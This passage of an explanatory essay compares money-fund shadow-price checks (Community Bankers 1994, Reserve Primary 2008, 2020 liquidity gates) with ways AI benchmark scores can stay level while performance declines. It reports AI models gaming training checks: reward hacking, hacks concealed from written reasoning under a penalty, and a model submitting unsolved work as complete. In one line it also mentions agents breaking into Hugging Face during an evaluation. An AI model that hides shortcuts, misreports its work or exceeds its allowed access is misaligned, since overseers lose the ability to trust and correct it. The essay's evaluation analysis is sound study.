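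The SEC also said it would strongly presume that a board had not ensured proper management if its fund failed to hold its price when conditions in the money markets were not highly unusual. Commenters objected, and the SEC replied that directors were not insurers of the fund and that it would judge them by a reasonable business standard. The presumption gives directors a reason to watch the portfolio carefully. It may also give them a reason to delay repricing, because repricing would suggest that they did their job badly.

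### Stricter limits from S&P and the European Union

Other bodies have set tighter limits on the same gap, with firmer consequences for exceeding them. The table compares the current US rule with S&P's criteria of June 2016 and the EU regulation as adopted in June 2017. Later revisions may have changed the S&P and EU figures.

| Standard | Market value at the limit | Gap in basis points | What follows beyond the limit |
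|---|---|---|---|
| EU, low-volatility funds | $0.9980 | 20 | Next purchase or redemption takes place at market value |
| S&P, AAAm rating | $0.9975 | 25 | Lower rating unless the fund recovers within five business days |
| S&P, AAm rating | $0.9970 | 30 | Same |
| S&P, Am rating | $0.9965 | 35 | Same |
| S&P, BBBm rating | $0.9960 | 40 | Same |
| US Rule 2a-7 | $0.9950 | 50 | Board promptly considers what to do |

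A fund that wanted to keep S&P Global Ratings' top grade thus had to stay within half the US threshold. The five days are the shortest recovery period in the criteria. Funds had 10 business days to repair a breach of the credit-quality limits and 20 for the maturity and diversification limits. S&P also expected each fund to have a written plan listing the gaps at which it would act, the action at each one and the person responsible. A fund lost one rating category if it had no such plan or if its managers couldn't explain how they would carry it out. The US rule requires written procedures, but not in that much detail.

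The European Union applies two tests to low-volatility funds, which may hold private debt and still offer a constant price under certain conditions. Under the first test, a fund may value an individual asset at amortized cost only if the asset matures within 75 days and its amortized cost is within 10 basis points of its market value. Otherwise the fund must use the market value. This prevents a badly mispriced holding from going unnoticed among many sound ones. The second test compares the whole fund's constant price with its market value. If they differ by more than 20 basis points, the fund automatically stops using the constant price.

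Under the EU regulation, the fund in the redemption example would already have lost its constant price. The departing investors would have received about $0.9960 a share, and the remaining investors would have paid nothing toward their exit. An automatic switch removes the temptation to delay, but investors can anticipate it. One who sees the gap reach 18 basis points can leave at the full price before the switch, for a gain of at most 20 basis points. EU funds must warn investors about the switch in writing before they invest.

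### Who sees the shadow price

For decades the shadow price was mainly a matter for boards. Under the 1979 orders, a fund stated in an attachment to its public quarterly report whether its board had acted to prevent dilution. The 1983 rule required a statement only when the board had acted. Outsiders could therefore learn about a remedy, but not about a gap the board had decided to tolerate. Funds did disclose their market values twice a year, according to the Investment Company Institute, but by then the figures could be months old.

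The 2010 reform required funds to report the shadow price to the SEC every month, to four decimal places. The SEC began publishing the figures in January 2011 with a 60-day delay, and the Institute expected many investors to see them for the first time then. The 2014 reform removed most of the remaining delay by requiring funds to post the figure daily on their websites by the next business day, along with figures for the previous six months. Funds must also post their daily net inflows or outflows, so readers can see whether a gap widened because investors were leaving.

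In *2014 Money Market Fund Reform Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), SEC staff explained that a stable-price fund must file a separate report when its market value falls more than a quarter of one percent below its intended price. That is half the gap at which the board must consider acting. A fund could hide the gap by merging its shares into a smaller number, which raises the value of each one. The staff said that such a fund must calculate the gap as if it had not merged them.

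With daily disclosure, a board with a 40-basis-point gap can no longer deliberate in private. Directors might act sooner, or investors might leave sooner, which would widen the gap as in the redemption example. The Institute's figures end before daily posting began, so they can't show which effect is stronger, but they suggest that shareholders would have had little warning in 2008 even with daily figures. In the week ending September 10, two business days before Lehman Brothers failed, 90 percent of the prime funds in its sample had shadow prices within 5 basis points of a dollar.

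## How the market-value check failed in 1994, 2008 and 2020

Only two US money funds have broken the buck in about half a century, a small one in 1994 and a very large one in 2008. Both had a market-value check, but for a time both relied on estimates of their holdings that were well above what dealers would pay. There were so few failures partly because parent companies paid to keep dozens of other funds at a dollar. Investors ran from funds again in 2020, and an SEC rule meant to prevent runs seems to have made this one worse.

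### Community Bankers, 1994

Community Bankers Mutual Fund of Boston ran a single government money fund and sold the shares mainly to small banks as an alternative to lending their spare cash overnight. *In the Matter of John E. Backlund* (1999) is the SEC's settlement order against the fund's president and three independent directors. *In the Matter of Craig S. Vanucci and Brian K. Andrew* (1999) is the agency's order against the fund's two portfolio managers.

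By March 1994 the managers had put about 27.5 percent of the fund into structured notes, a type of debt whose interest rate adjusts by a formula. Each note was issued by a US government agency or had its principal guaranteed by the government or an agency, so default was a smaller risk than a fall in the notes' value when interest rates rose. Some notes of this type, for example, had capped interest rates, which could not keep up once market rates passed the cap.

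The Federal Reserve raised rates in February and March. Many dealers then sharply cut their bids for the notes or stopped quoting them. The gap between dealers' buying and selling prices, usually 25 to 50 basis points, grew to between 200 and 400.

Until then, the fund's market-value check had used dealers' quotations for every holding. The managers reported "anomalies" in the prices of the notes. On April 12 the board changed the procedure so that the fund could instead use the board's "fair value" estimates, which the rule allowed if they reflected current market conditions. According to the SEC, the change let the board keep using amortized cost, which the old method would have forced it to give up.

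By June the same share had several values:

| Value of one share | Amount |
|---|---|
| Price at which investors bought and sold | $1.00 |
| Check using fair value | $0.995 to $0.997 |
| Check using dealers' bids | about $0.984 |
| Amount investors eventually received | $0.961 |

The figure of $0.984 comes from a shortfall of about $2.1 million on net assets of $130 million. This gap of 160 basis points is more than three times the threshold. The fair-value figures all stayed within the threshold, with the lowest exactly at the limit.

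The SEC did not fault the board for switching methods in April. Dealers' bids can be poor evidence in a disorderly market, and the directors believed the trouble was temporary. In May they halted purchases of the notes and told the managers to sell some. But at the same meeting the president told the directors that the values would stay as they were until dealers thought the Federal Reserve had stopped tightening. This was close to the excuse about future interest rates that the SEC had ruled out in 1983.

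The SEC dated the violation to the June 17 meeting, concluding that from that day the directors had no reasonable basis for calling the problem temporary. By then rates had risen twice more and the bids had not recovered. The managers said the notes would probably not return to full value until they matured, years later. The board was also looking for outside money, and one proposal was to sell the notes to the banks that owned the fund's adviser.

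The fund nevertheless kept selling and redeeming shares at $1.00 until late September, when it began to liquidate. Shareholders lost about $2.5 million, not counting what some later recovered in a lawsuit. At 3.9 cents a share, that implies about 64 million shares, roughly half the number in June. The total loss had therefore grown only modestly since June, but it was spread over fewer shares. Most of the fall from $0.984 to $0.961 came from paying departing investors a full dollar, as in the earlier redemption example.

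The president paid a $10,000 penalty and accepted a one-year suspension, and the three directors paid $5,000 each. All four settled without admitting most of the findings about their conduct.

### Reserve Primary, 2008

The Reserve Primary Fund, the first money fund, had $62.5 billion in assets on September 14, 2008. It held $785 million in debt from the investment bank Lehman Brothers, which announced that day that it would file for bankruptcy. Lehman's debt was only 1.26 percent of the fund, but if the debt lost about 40 percent of its value, the fund would lose 50 basis points. The fund's ability to keep its $1 share price therefore depended on whether the debt was worth more than about 60 cents on the dollar.

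The table values the other holdings at cost and ignores redemptions.

| Value of Lehman debt, per dollar owed | Value of one fund share |
|---|---|
| 100 cents | $1.0000 |
| 80 cents | $0.9975 |
| 60 cents | $0.9950 |
| 40 cents | $0.9925 |
| 30 cents | $0.9912 |
| 0 cents | $0.9874 |

The most detailed account of the next two days comes from the SEC's complaint against the fund's adviser, Reserve Management Company, and the father and son who ran it, Bruce Bent Sr. and Bruce Bent II. Judge Paul Gardephe summarized the complaint in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Reserve Management Company, Inc* when he allowed the case to go ahead. At that stage a judge must treat the allegations as true.

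The board met at 9:30 a.m. on September 15. The Bents and the adviser's chief investment officer reported that Lehman's debt had no valid market, but that bids ranged from 45 to 80 cents on the dollar. According to the SEC, the adviser did not share with the board data suggesting that the debt would trade no higher than 30 to 40 cents. Bent Sr. recommended valuing the debt at face value, though he conceded that he would not let the adviser buy any at that price. The trustees chose 80 cents, the top of the range they had heard, which kept the share value at about $0.9975. Valuing the debt at 40 cents would have caused an immediate breach.

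At 10:10 a.m. the fund's custodian bank, State Street, stopped paying redemptions after processing $10 billion. According to the SEC, nobody told the trustees about this when the board met again at 1:00 p.m., and the Bents understated the redemptions. They also said that the adviser would provide money to protect the one-dollar price. The trustees' lawyer asked whether the adviser could afford to, and Bent Sr. assured them that it could. Sales staff passed the promise on to investors, and internal emails suggest that it slowed withdrawals.

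The trustees had heard that afternoon that investors had asked to withdraw $5 billion. The next morning they learned that the figure was about $24.6 billion and that there was no support agreement. At 4:00 p.m. that day, the fund valued its Lehman debt at zero and announced a share price of $0.97. The adviser later conceded that the fund had already broken the buck by 11:00 that morning, and blamed an administrative error.

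The loss of the Lehman debt alone would have lowered the price only to about $0.987. But redemption requests had reached about $40 billion. If those investors had received a full dollar a share, the remaining $22.5 billion in shares would have absorbed the whole $785 million loss, leaving each share worth about $0.965, close to the announced price.

The eventual loss was much smaller. The fund sold its Lehman debt for 22 cents on the dollar, according to Crane Data, a publisher of money-fund news. The SEC's *Reserve Primary Fund Distributes Assets to Investors* (2010) reported that the court had ordered the fund to divide its remaining assets in proportion to investors' claims. By July 2010, investors had received about 99 percent of their money. Both of the fund's official values for the debt, 80 cents on Monday and zero on Tuesday, were far from the sale price. That price doesn't prove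 what the debt would have fetched in September 2008, but it shows how little information the board had when it valued the debt.

Checking more often wouldn't have solved this. The prospectus required the fund to calculate its share value every hour, but the SEC (2009) alleged that the fund could not produce a meaningful figure because the trustees lacked accurate information about redemptions and the Lehman debt.

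In 2012, the jury in the SEC's case found the two Reserve companies liable for fraud, cleared Bent Sr. of everything and found Bent II liable on one negligence claim out of seven counts. The Los Angeles Times headlined its report *SEC wins partial victory in case against money-market fund* (2012), while the law firm Orrick titled its own *SEC Suffers Defeat in Trial Against “Break the Buck” Executives*. The verdict supports the claim that the companies misled people, but it doesn't establish every detail of who knew what at each meeting.

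### Amortized cost inside the check

In October 2008 the SEC's staff let money funds use amortized cost in the market-value check itself. The Investment Company Institute had asked for this relief, and the staff granted it in a no-action letter, which is an assurance that the staff will not recommend enforcement against a particular practice. The Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *SEC No-Action Letter* (2008) lists the conditions:

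- The security had to mature within 60 days, and the fund could not count an earlier interest-rate reset as the maturity date.
- It had to be a "first tier" security, which usually meant the highest short-term credit rating.
- The fund had to expect, reasonably, to hold it to maturity.

A fund still could not use amortized cost where the circumstances made it inappropriate, for example because the borrower's credit had weakened.

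According to passages of the letter quoted by Crane Data, the 60-day limit comes from a position the SEC took in 1977. Other mutual funds could still value debts within that limit at amortized cost, but money funds had to use market values for them in the check. The letter suspended that requirement until January 12, 2009.

For an eligible security, the fund was now comparing amortized cost with itself, so the gap was zero whatever the market did. Suppose every holding in a fund was worth 60 basis points less than its amortized cost, and 70 percent of the portfolio was eligible. The true gap would be 60 basis points, which is a breach. The fund would measure the gap only on the other 30 percent and report 0.3 × 60 = 18 basis points.

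The industry argued that market prices had stopped being informative because few securities were trading and quotations could be far below what a healthy borrower would repay a few weeks later. The Institute added that the companies that supplied prices to funds sometimes couldn't give meaningful ones because their own data had become unreliable. This is a strong argument for a fund that really will hold a sound 30-day note to maturity, since it doesn't have to sell at the price a desperate seller would accept.

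In a statement that Crane Data reproduced, the rating agency Moody's accepted that boards had a legitimate interest in the economic value of assets they meant to keep. But it said the liquidation price may matter more in times of stress, because heavy redemptions can force a fund to sell at a loss. Moody's said it would keep asking the funds it rated for the market value of every holding. Ireland's regulator had meanwhile granted similar relief for securities with up to 90 days left to maturity.

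The letter thus weakened the check during the worst stress the industry had known. The timing was partly defensible because the Treasury had begun guaranteeing money funds three weeks earlier, so investors had less reason to run and funds were more likely to hold their debt to maturity. But in that case the guarantee was protecting investors, and the weakened check added little. The staff let the relief expire on schedule, citing current market conditions, according to an Institute memo that Crane Data (2009) quoted.

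### Losses that sponsors covered

Most funds with large losses in 2008 never had to announce them, because their *sponsors* covered the losses. A sponsor is the firm that manages a fund, or that firm's parent company. A sponsor can give the fund cash, buy a damaged security for more than it is worth, or promise to cover losses up to a limit.

Suppose a $1 billion fund carries a security on its books at $20 million, but the security would now sell for only $12 million. The $8 million loss puts the fund's shadow price 80 basis points below $1.00. If the sponsor buys the security for $20 million, the shadow price returns to $1.00. The new figure is accurate because the fund now has the money, but anyone who looks only at the share price or the restored shadow price won't learn that the fund made a bad investment.

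Several researchers have tried to count these rescues. Moody's did so in *Sponsor Support Key to Money Market Funds* (2010). The Boston Fed (2012) summarized its own economists' study of audited accounts. *Twenty-Eight Money Market Funds That Could Have Broken the Buck* (Cipriani, Holscher and colleagues, 2013) used confidential figures that funds had reported to the government during the crisis.

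| Source | Period | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Moody's | 1972 to mid-2007 | 146 US and European funds would have broken the buck without support |
| Moody's | August 2007 to December 2009 | 62 US and European funds received support |
| Boston Fed | 2007 to 2011 | 78 of 341 US prime funds received support; at least 21 would otherwise have broken the buck |
| Cipriani and colleagues | September 5 to October 17, 2008 | 29 US funds reported values below $0.9950 |

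The counts differ because the studies used different methods. The Boston Fed's economists counted only cash gifts and purchases above fair value, which came to at least $4.4 billion. They classed a fund as rescued from breaking the buck if the support it received in one year exceeded half a percent of its assets. Adding up each fund's support over all five years raises the number of rescued funds from 21 to 31. Moody's included guarantees and help with liquidity, and put the cost to at least 20 firms in the US and Europe at $12.1 billion or more.

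The confidential figures are the most direct evidence of the size of the losses. Under the Treasury's guarantee program, a fund whose shadow price fell below $0.9975 had to report, at least weekly, what the price would have been without certain kinds of support. The 29 funds that fell below $0.9950 were down an average of 2.2 percent at their lowest points. One fell to $0.903, and five were already below $0.9950 before Lehman's bankruptcy. The figures probably understate the losses, because some sponsors had already given the funds cash or bought bad securities from them, and the funds did not have to subtract that help.

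None of this showed in the average for prime funds in the Investment Company Institute's sample, which stayed at or above $0.9980.

Shareholders benefited when managers paid for their own mistakes, but Anadu, Brady and Cooper argue in *The stability of prime money market mutual funds* that this support obscured the credit risk the funds were taking. An investor comparing yields saw two funds at $1.00 and could not easily tell that one had needed a rescue. Cipriani and colleagues conclude that Reserve Primary was unique in 2008 only because its sponsor could not absorb the loss. Investors were relying on the sponsor's finances as well as the fund's portfolio, but the market-value check measured only the portfolio.

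Sponsors also had no duty to pay. Before the crisis, rescues usually cost them little, because they tended to recover 75 to 100 percent of what they were owed on damaged securities. The recovery rate on Lehman's senior debt was around 22 percent. Moody's warned that larger funds, thinner profit margins and lower recoveries could make sponsors less willing to help next time. It also thought several might refuse at once, since refusing would hurt a firm's reputation less if its competitors refused too.

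In September 2008, Reserve's failure set off withdrawals of hundreds of billions of dollars across the industry, according to *Breaking Bucks*, law professor William Birdthistle's 2010 critique of the SEC's response. On September 19 the Treasury announced that it would protect investors in participating funds from losses if a fund broke the buck. The funds paid a fee for this protection, according to *Temporary Guarantee Program for Money Market Funds*, a study of the program. Birdthistle argues that sponsors may now expect the government to step in again, which gives them a reason to take more risk.

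### The liquidity threshold in 2020

After 2008 the SEC tried to give funds a way to slow a run. Under a 2014 reform that took effect in 2016, a prime or tax-exempt fund could charge investors a fee for withdrawing, or temporarily stop withdrawals with a "gate", once its weekly liquid assets fell below 30 percent of the total. Weekly liquid assets are holdings the fund could turn into cash within a week. Large investors could track this percentage and see how close a fund was to the threshold.

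A fund that pays departing investors out of its liquid assets moves toward the line with every withdrawal. If liquid assets start at L percent of the fund, they reach 30 percent when investors have withdrawn

(L − 30) ÷ 0.7 percent of the fund.

A fund that starts at 45 percent can pay out about 21 percent of its assets before it reaches the line, while one that starts at 35 percent can pay out only about 7 percent. Investors in the second fund have good reason to watch one another, because each withdrawal makes a fee or a gate more likely for those who remain. A company that needs cash for payroll might fear a week's delay more than a loss of half a cent a share.

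In March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, investors behaved much as this reasoning predicts. Li, Li and colleagues (2021) found in *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions* that the possibility of fees and gates made the run on prime funds worse. The outflows were so severe that the Federal Reserve created an emergency lending program for money funds. Prime funds for institutions already had floating share prices, so their investors were not simply rushing to collect a full dollar for shares worth less.

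Investors might leave a fund that is short of cash even if no rule mentioned 30 percent, so the effects of low liquidity and the threshold are hard to separate. Retail prime funds offer a partial comparison. They also had large outflows, but money did not leave faster from those closer to the threshold, perhaps because individuals seldom follow a fund's liquidity. This fits the view that the threshold mattered mainly to investors who were watching it, though institutions and individuals differ in many other ways.

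In 2023 the SEC ended the link between a fund's liquidity and its power to impose fees or gates. It also raised the minimum for weekly liquid assets from 30 to 50 percent and the minimum for daily liquid assets from 10 to 25 percent. Institutional prime and tax-exempt funds must now generally charge a fee on days when net withdrawals exceed 5 percent of their assets. Investors can still try to predict when a fund will charge the fee, but they can no longer do so by watching its published liquidity figure fall toward a threshold.

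European regulators have chosen larger holdings of liquid assets and closer supervision. The law firm Dillon Eustace's *Central Bank of Ireland Publishes Consultation on Guidance for Money Market Fund* (2026) describes proposals from June 2026 that follow European Commission recommendations. Constant-price government debt funds and low-volatility funds would aim to hold 40 percent in weekly liquid assets, above the legal minimum of 30 percent. For variable-price funds, the figure would rise from 15 to 20 percent.

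A fund that stayed below the new level for more than 10 business days would have to notify the Irish central bank and explain why, and the central bank would then supervise it more closely. French and Luxembourg regulators were consulting on similar guidance, and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority said it planned to expect the same levels. The proposals attach no fee or gate to the higher levels, so investors have less to gain by leaving just before a fund falls to one. But a fund can also stay below them for some time and face only questions from its supervisor.

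### Five ways a check can fail

These failures do not depend on anything peculiar to short-term debt, and an AI evaluator's side test could suffer from versions of all five.

1. **The people in charge change the method under pressure.** The change may be legal and even sensible at first. It becomes dangerous when it has no end date and nobody has said what evidence would reverse it. Community Bankers' board could have set both in April.
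2. **The inputs are unreliable.** Prices may be missing because nobody is trading, or the people with the best information may not pass it on. Repeating the calculation every hour doesn't help with either problem.
3. **The authority relaxes the check when it is most needed.** Stress makes measurements noisier and bad results more likely, so a request for relief can be reasonable and self-serving at once. An expiry date limits the harm. So would continued publication of the strict figure next to the relaxed one.
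4. **An outsider closes the gap.** The reading returns to normal, but the practices that caused the loss may continue. A record of the gap before the rescue would preserve the warning.
5. **People act before a known threshold.** If crossing a line will hurt them, they have a reason to move while the reading is still acceptable, and their moves can push it over. Publishing the reading makes the other four failures harder to hide, but it also makes this one easier.

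## How a headline score can stay level while performance worsens

Suppose users complain that an AI model has got worse, but its published score is still 90 percent. The users could be wrong. If they are right, there are three possible situations, and rerunning the old benchmark would reveal at most one of them.

| What happened | The model | The benchmark | Would rerunning the old benchmark show it? |
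|---|---|---|---|
| The deployed system got worse | Same name, different system | Unchanged | Perhaps, if the decline is large and the test uses the service that customers use |
| A new model does worse on harder work | Replaced | Unchanged | No, because the old and new scores match |
| The benchmark no longer measures what it did | Unchanged | Changed, leaked or out of date | No, because the model answers much as before |

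They can also happen together. A company may release a weaker model just as its benchmark becomes too easy to show the weakness.

### When the deployed system changes

The name of an AI product covers more than the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The provider also writes hidden instructions that accompany each request, decides how much computing the model may use before it answers, and chooses which servers handle the work. It may also compress the weights to make the model cheaper to run. Any of this can change while the name and the published score stay the same. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reviewed 164 scholarly works and about 100 practitioner records, and concluded that many apparent model failures start in the system around the model.

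Changing only the amount of computing a model uses can make a large difference to its score. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) collects the scores of 34 models on SWE-bench Verified, which tests coding, and GPQA Diamond, which tests graduate-level science, and fits a line that predicts a model's science score from its coding score. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ran with the same weights at a very high computing setting instead of the standard one, its science score rose 7.8 points relative to that line. If a provider published the high-compute result but sold mostly the standard service, the score would be accurate only for a product that few customers used.

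*A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently made Claude models' answers worse in August and early September 2025. One bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8 percent of that model's requests at first, and 16 percent in the worst hour after a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

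Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the degradation users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Another possible reason is that average accuracy changes little when few requests are affected. Suppose accuracy was 90 percent on the right servers and 60 percent on the wrong ones (the postmortem gives no such figures). With 0.8 percent of requests affected, average accuracy falls by 0.24 points, much less than the chance variation on a test of a thousand questions. With 16 percent affected, it falls by 4.8 points, but only a test run during the hour when that many requests were affected would show the full drop. Some users had a far worse week than the average implies, because a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have later messages sent there too.

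### Scores near the ceiling

A new model can match its predecessor's score and still be worse at the difficult part of the job. Take a test with 950 routine questions and 50 hard ones:

| | Routine questions right | Hard questions right | Headline score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 930 of 950 | 30 of 50 | 96.0% |
| New model | 940 of 950 | 20 of 50 | 96.0% |

Success on the hard questions has fallen from 60 to 40 percent. Ten more correct answers on the routine questions, a gain of about one percentage point on that part of the test, are enough to keep the headline score level.

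The best models in Amin's data were already bunched together in this way. The top five at coding were within 1.3 points of one another on SWE-bench Verified, but their science scores spanned 9.1 points. Across all 34 models, the coding score predicted the science score only to within about 16 points either way. Most of the scores came from the developers. The data stop in March 2026, so the exact spreads are out of date, and the crowding at the top has become worse since then.

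OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post for a model released in 2026, reports scores of 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test; 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well a model handles unfamiliar environments; and 100 percent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. The post describes such scores as the most the tests can measure. The ExploitBench score is the most awkward of the three for a safety team, because skill at breaking into computers is itself a hazard. If the next model is a much more capable attacker, it will also score 100 percent.

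OpenAI also designed a test of whether a model respects its user's intentions and restrains its own behavior. It modeled the test on the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. A test based on a real failure is unlikely to be trivial for every model. But once developers train models to avoid that failure, scores can reach the maximum on this test too.

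### Equal index scores, unequal work

The research group Epoch AI has compared models' benchmark results with their performance on its own office work. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. In a separate test, Epoch gives models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grades the results by the criteria it would use to judge an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that a score of 100 percent would mean Epoch could safely automate the task.

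The October 2026 round covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65 percent each. They were also close on the index, at 164 and 166 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

In November Epoch tested newer versions of both models. Claude Fable 5.2 had just set an index record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and GPT-6.2 Astra matched it, according to Mowshowitz (2026, *AI #195*). But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra at 65 percent on Epoch's work, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models tested in November met the employee standard on any task.

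| Model | Round | Index | Epoch's work tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October | 164 | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 166 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 174 | 82% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | about 174 | 65% |

The November result shows that a company could replace one of these models with the other, lose 17 points on this kind of work, and report the same index score, although neither model had itself deteriorated. The number of tasks is small, but one bad task can't explain the difference. With 11 tasks, as in October, dropping from a perfect score to zero on one task would lower a model's average by only 9 points.

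In the two Astra rows, the newer model is about 8 points higher on the index but no better at the work. This is at most a hint, since it may be a coincidence, or Epoch may have changed the tasks or the grading between rounds. If the rounds are comparable, all of the gain was in things that benchmarks measure but Epoch's staff don't need.

### An average that hides a weak part

In any headline score that combines several subjects, a gain in one can offset a loss in another. Suppose a test has four equally weighted parts and a model scores 90 percent on each. Its successor scores 95 percent on three parts and 75 percent on the fourth. The average is still 90 percent, but the new model scores 15 points lower for a customer who needs only the fourth part.

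A decline on a small group of questions is even easier to miss. If 5 percent of the questions are in Swahili and accuracy on them falls from 80 to 40 percent, the average drops by 2 points. A gain of about 2.1 points on the other questions would bring the average back to where it was.

GPT-6 Astra's index score is a mild example. In Lee's breakdown, it led Fable 5.1 overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but scored 164 in software engineering to Fable 5.1's 167. These differences are small, and Epoch's October newsletter gave Fable 5.1 an overall score of 166, not 164, so a two-point lead is weak evidence. The weakness in software engineering seems better supported, because another organization found something similar in the next version. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on 206 tasks in 11 fields, but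 called it bad at software engineering.

An evaluator can reveal such a decline with little extra work by publishing scores for groups of questions next to the average. But each group has fewer questions than the full test, so its score is noisier, and someone has to choose the groups before knowing where performance will worsen.

### Contamination and lucky variants

Contamination can hold a score level if it grows from one model to the next. Assume for simplicity that a model answers every question it saw in training correctly. Then

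headline = (share seen × 100) + (share unseen × true accuracy).

An old model saw 20 percent of the questions and has a true accuracy of 80 percent, so it scores 20 + 64 = 84. Its successor saw 36 percent and has a true accuracy of 75 percent, so it scores 36 + 48 = 84. The earlier finding that contamination leaves rankings mostly intact may hold for two models released at about the same time, but it need not hold for this year's model and last year's if the questions have spread further across the web in the meantime.

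Selection can have the same effect without any leak. A developer often trains several versions of a model, tests them all and publishes the best result. On a 500-question test, a model with a true accuracy of 85 percent will typically score within about 1.6 points of that figure, depending on which questions happen to be chosen. Suppose its successor has a true accuracy of 82.5 percent and the developer tests ten equally good variants of it. If their chance errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 2.6 points above the true figure on average, or 85.1 percent, compared with an expected 85 percent for the old model tested once.

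That example overstates the problem somewhat, because variants of one model tend to miss the same questions, so their luck is not independent. It also omits that a developer who keeps adjusting the model after each test searches for a high score more efficiently than one who draws ten variants at random, which makes the problem worse. In either case, a fresh set of questions would remove the lucky part of the score, but nobody would see the difference unless someone ran that test.

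### Training toward the measured behavior

Developers sometimes train a model against the same signal that an evaluator uses. In October 2026, Google described such a case involving *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high training score through an unintended shortcut, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a developer can read it to look for shortcuts.

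*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning in one small training run. The run did not produce any released model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

| Measure | Change over the run |
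|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Google also looked at a similar run in which it had stopped the penalty from reaching the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. However, one pair of runs can't show how large the effect would be in a bigger model.

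An evaluator who used the amount of hacking talk as the headline score would have reported a large improvement. Suppose, as a rough estimate, that the number of hacks rose by the same 26 percent as their telltale features. For every 100 hacks at the start, there would be 126 at the end. Silent hacks would rise from about 11 to 46, and hacks the model admitted would fall only from 89 to 80. The evaluator would therefore have missed the rise in total hacking and greatly overestimated the decline in admitted hacking.

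Dragan and Popa use the case to explain why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. A measure stays useful for longer if developers do not use it in training, which is also a reason to keep held-out questions away from them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which might let developers find such effects before an evaluator has to.

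A poor measure can mislead even if nobody trains a model toward it. Jarmak describes 1,750 runs of four models on 50 programming tasks. One model submitted work in every run, but an outside check found that it had solved the task in only 44 percent of its runs. A headline figure that counted its submissions as "tasks completed" would be 100 percent, and would stay at 100 percent if the share solved fell to 30 percent.

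### When the benchmark changes and the model does not

Evaluators should correct their tests, but a correction can change what a score means. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. The evaluator then removes 10 disputed questions, 3 of which the model had answered correctly, so its score on the remaining 90 is 77, or 85.6 percent. If the deployed system later gets worse and answers only 72 of the 90 correctly, the published score is 80 percent, the same as the original score.

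Such corrections are probably common. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch's October reviews graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, while four more did not provide enough information to judge. Epoch also edited its own work test. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Removing a task that models have mastered lowers the average, so this kind of edit can keep a score level while models improve. An evaluator can avoid both errors by rescoring old results on the new set of questions whenever the set changes.

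A score depends on the test's settings as well as its questions. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It allowed them so little text that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. A human evaluator could make the same mistake. Conversely, raising the allowance between two rounds of testing could offset a real decline in performance.

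A benchmark can also go out of date while its questions stay the same. Suppose a model scored 90 percent on a fixed set of programming questions in 2024. The same model will score about 90 percent on them now, but its users have moved to newer versions of their software, and it might score only 70 percent on questions about those versions. If the model can search the web, its score on the old questions may even rise, because it can look up published answers.

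### Why waiting does not help

The gap between a sound Treasury bill's amortized cost and its market value closes by the day the bill matures, so a fund's board can sometimes justify waiting out a breach. An AI score has no maturity date, so a headline score that is 5 points too high today will still be 5 points too high in 90 days unless someone reruns the test, repairs the system or withdraws the score.

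Some differences between a headline score and a held-out score shrink by themselves. If the held-out score was low this week because the model was unlucky with the questions, it will probably be higher next week, so waiting for another result is a sensible way to find out whether anything is wrong. But waiting does not fix a real problem, and some of the mechanisms above tend to get worse with time because questions keep leaking and developers keep adjusting their models to the test.

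The gap can also narrow without any improvement in the model's ability. Suppose a model scores 90 percent on the headline test and 64 percent on the held-out measure, and the held-out questions then leak into the next version's training data. The held-out score rises to 75 percent, which narrows the gap from 26 points to 15, but the headline score is still wrong. The 2008 no-action letter shrank the measured gap in a similar way, by letting funds use amortized cost in the market-value check.

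## Building the harder held-out measure

The choice of held-out questions decides which kinds of trouble the side test can find.

### Three kinds of held-out questions

A *private twin* is a second test of the same kind and difficulty as the public one. The cleanest way to make one is to write a large set of questions, split it at random and publish half. A *harder private test*, the kind used in the four-step design, has more difficult tasks. A *stream* gets new questions on a schedule, ideally ones newer than the model's training data.

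| Type | Deterioration it can reveal | What a gap means | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private twin | The public questions have leaked, or developers have tuned models to them | The headline probably overstates ability on questions of this kind | Training on similar questions, which raises both scores |
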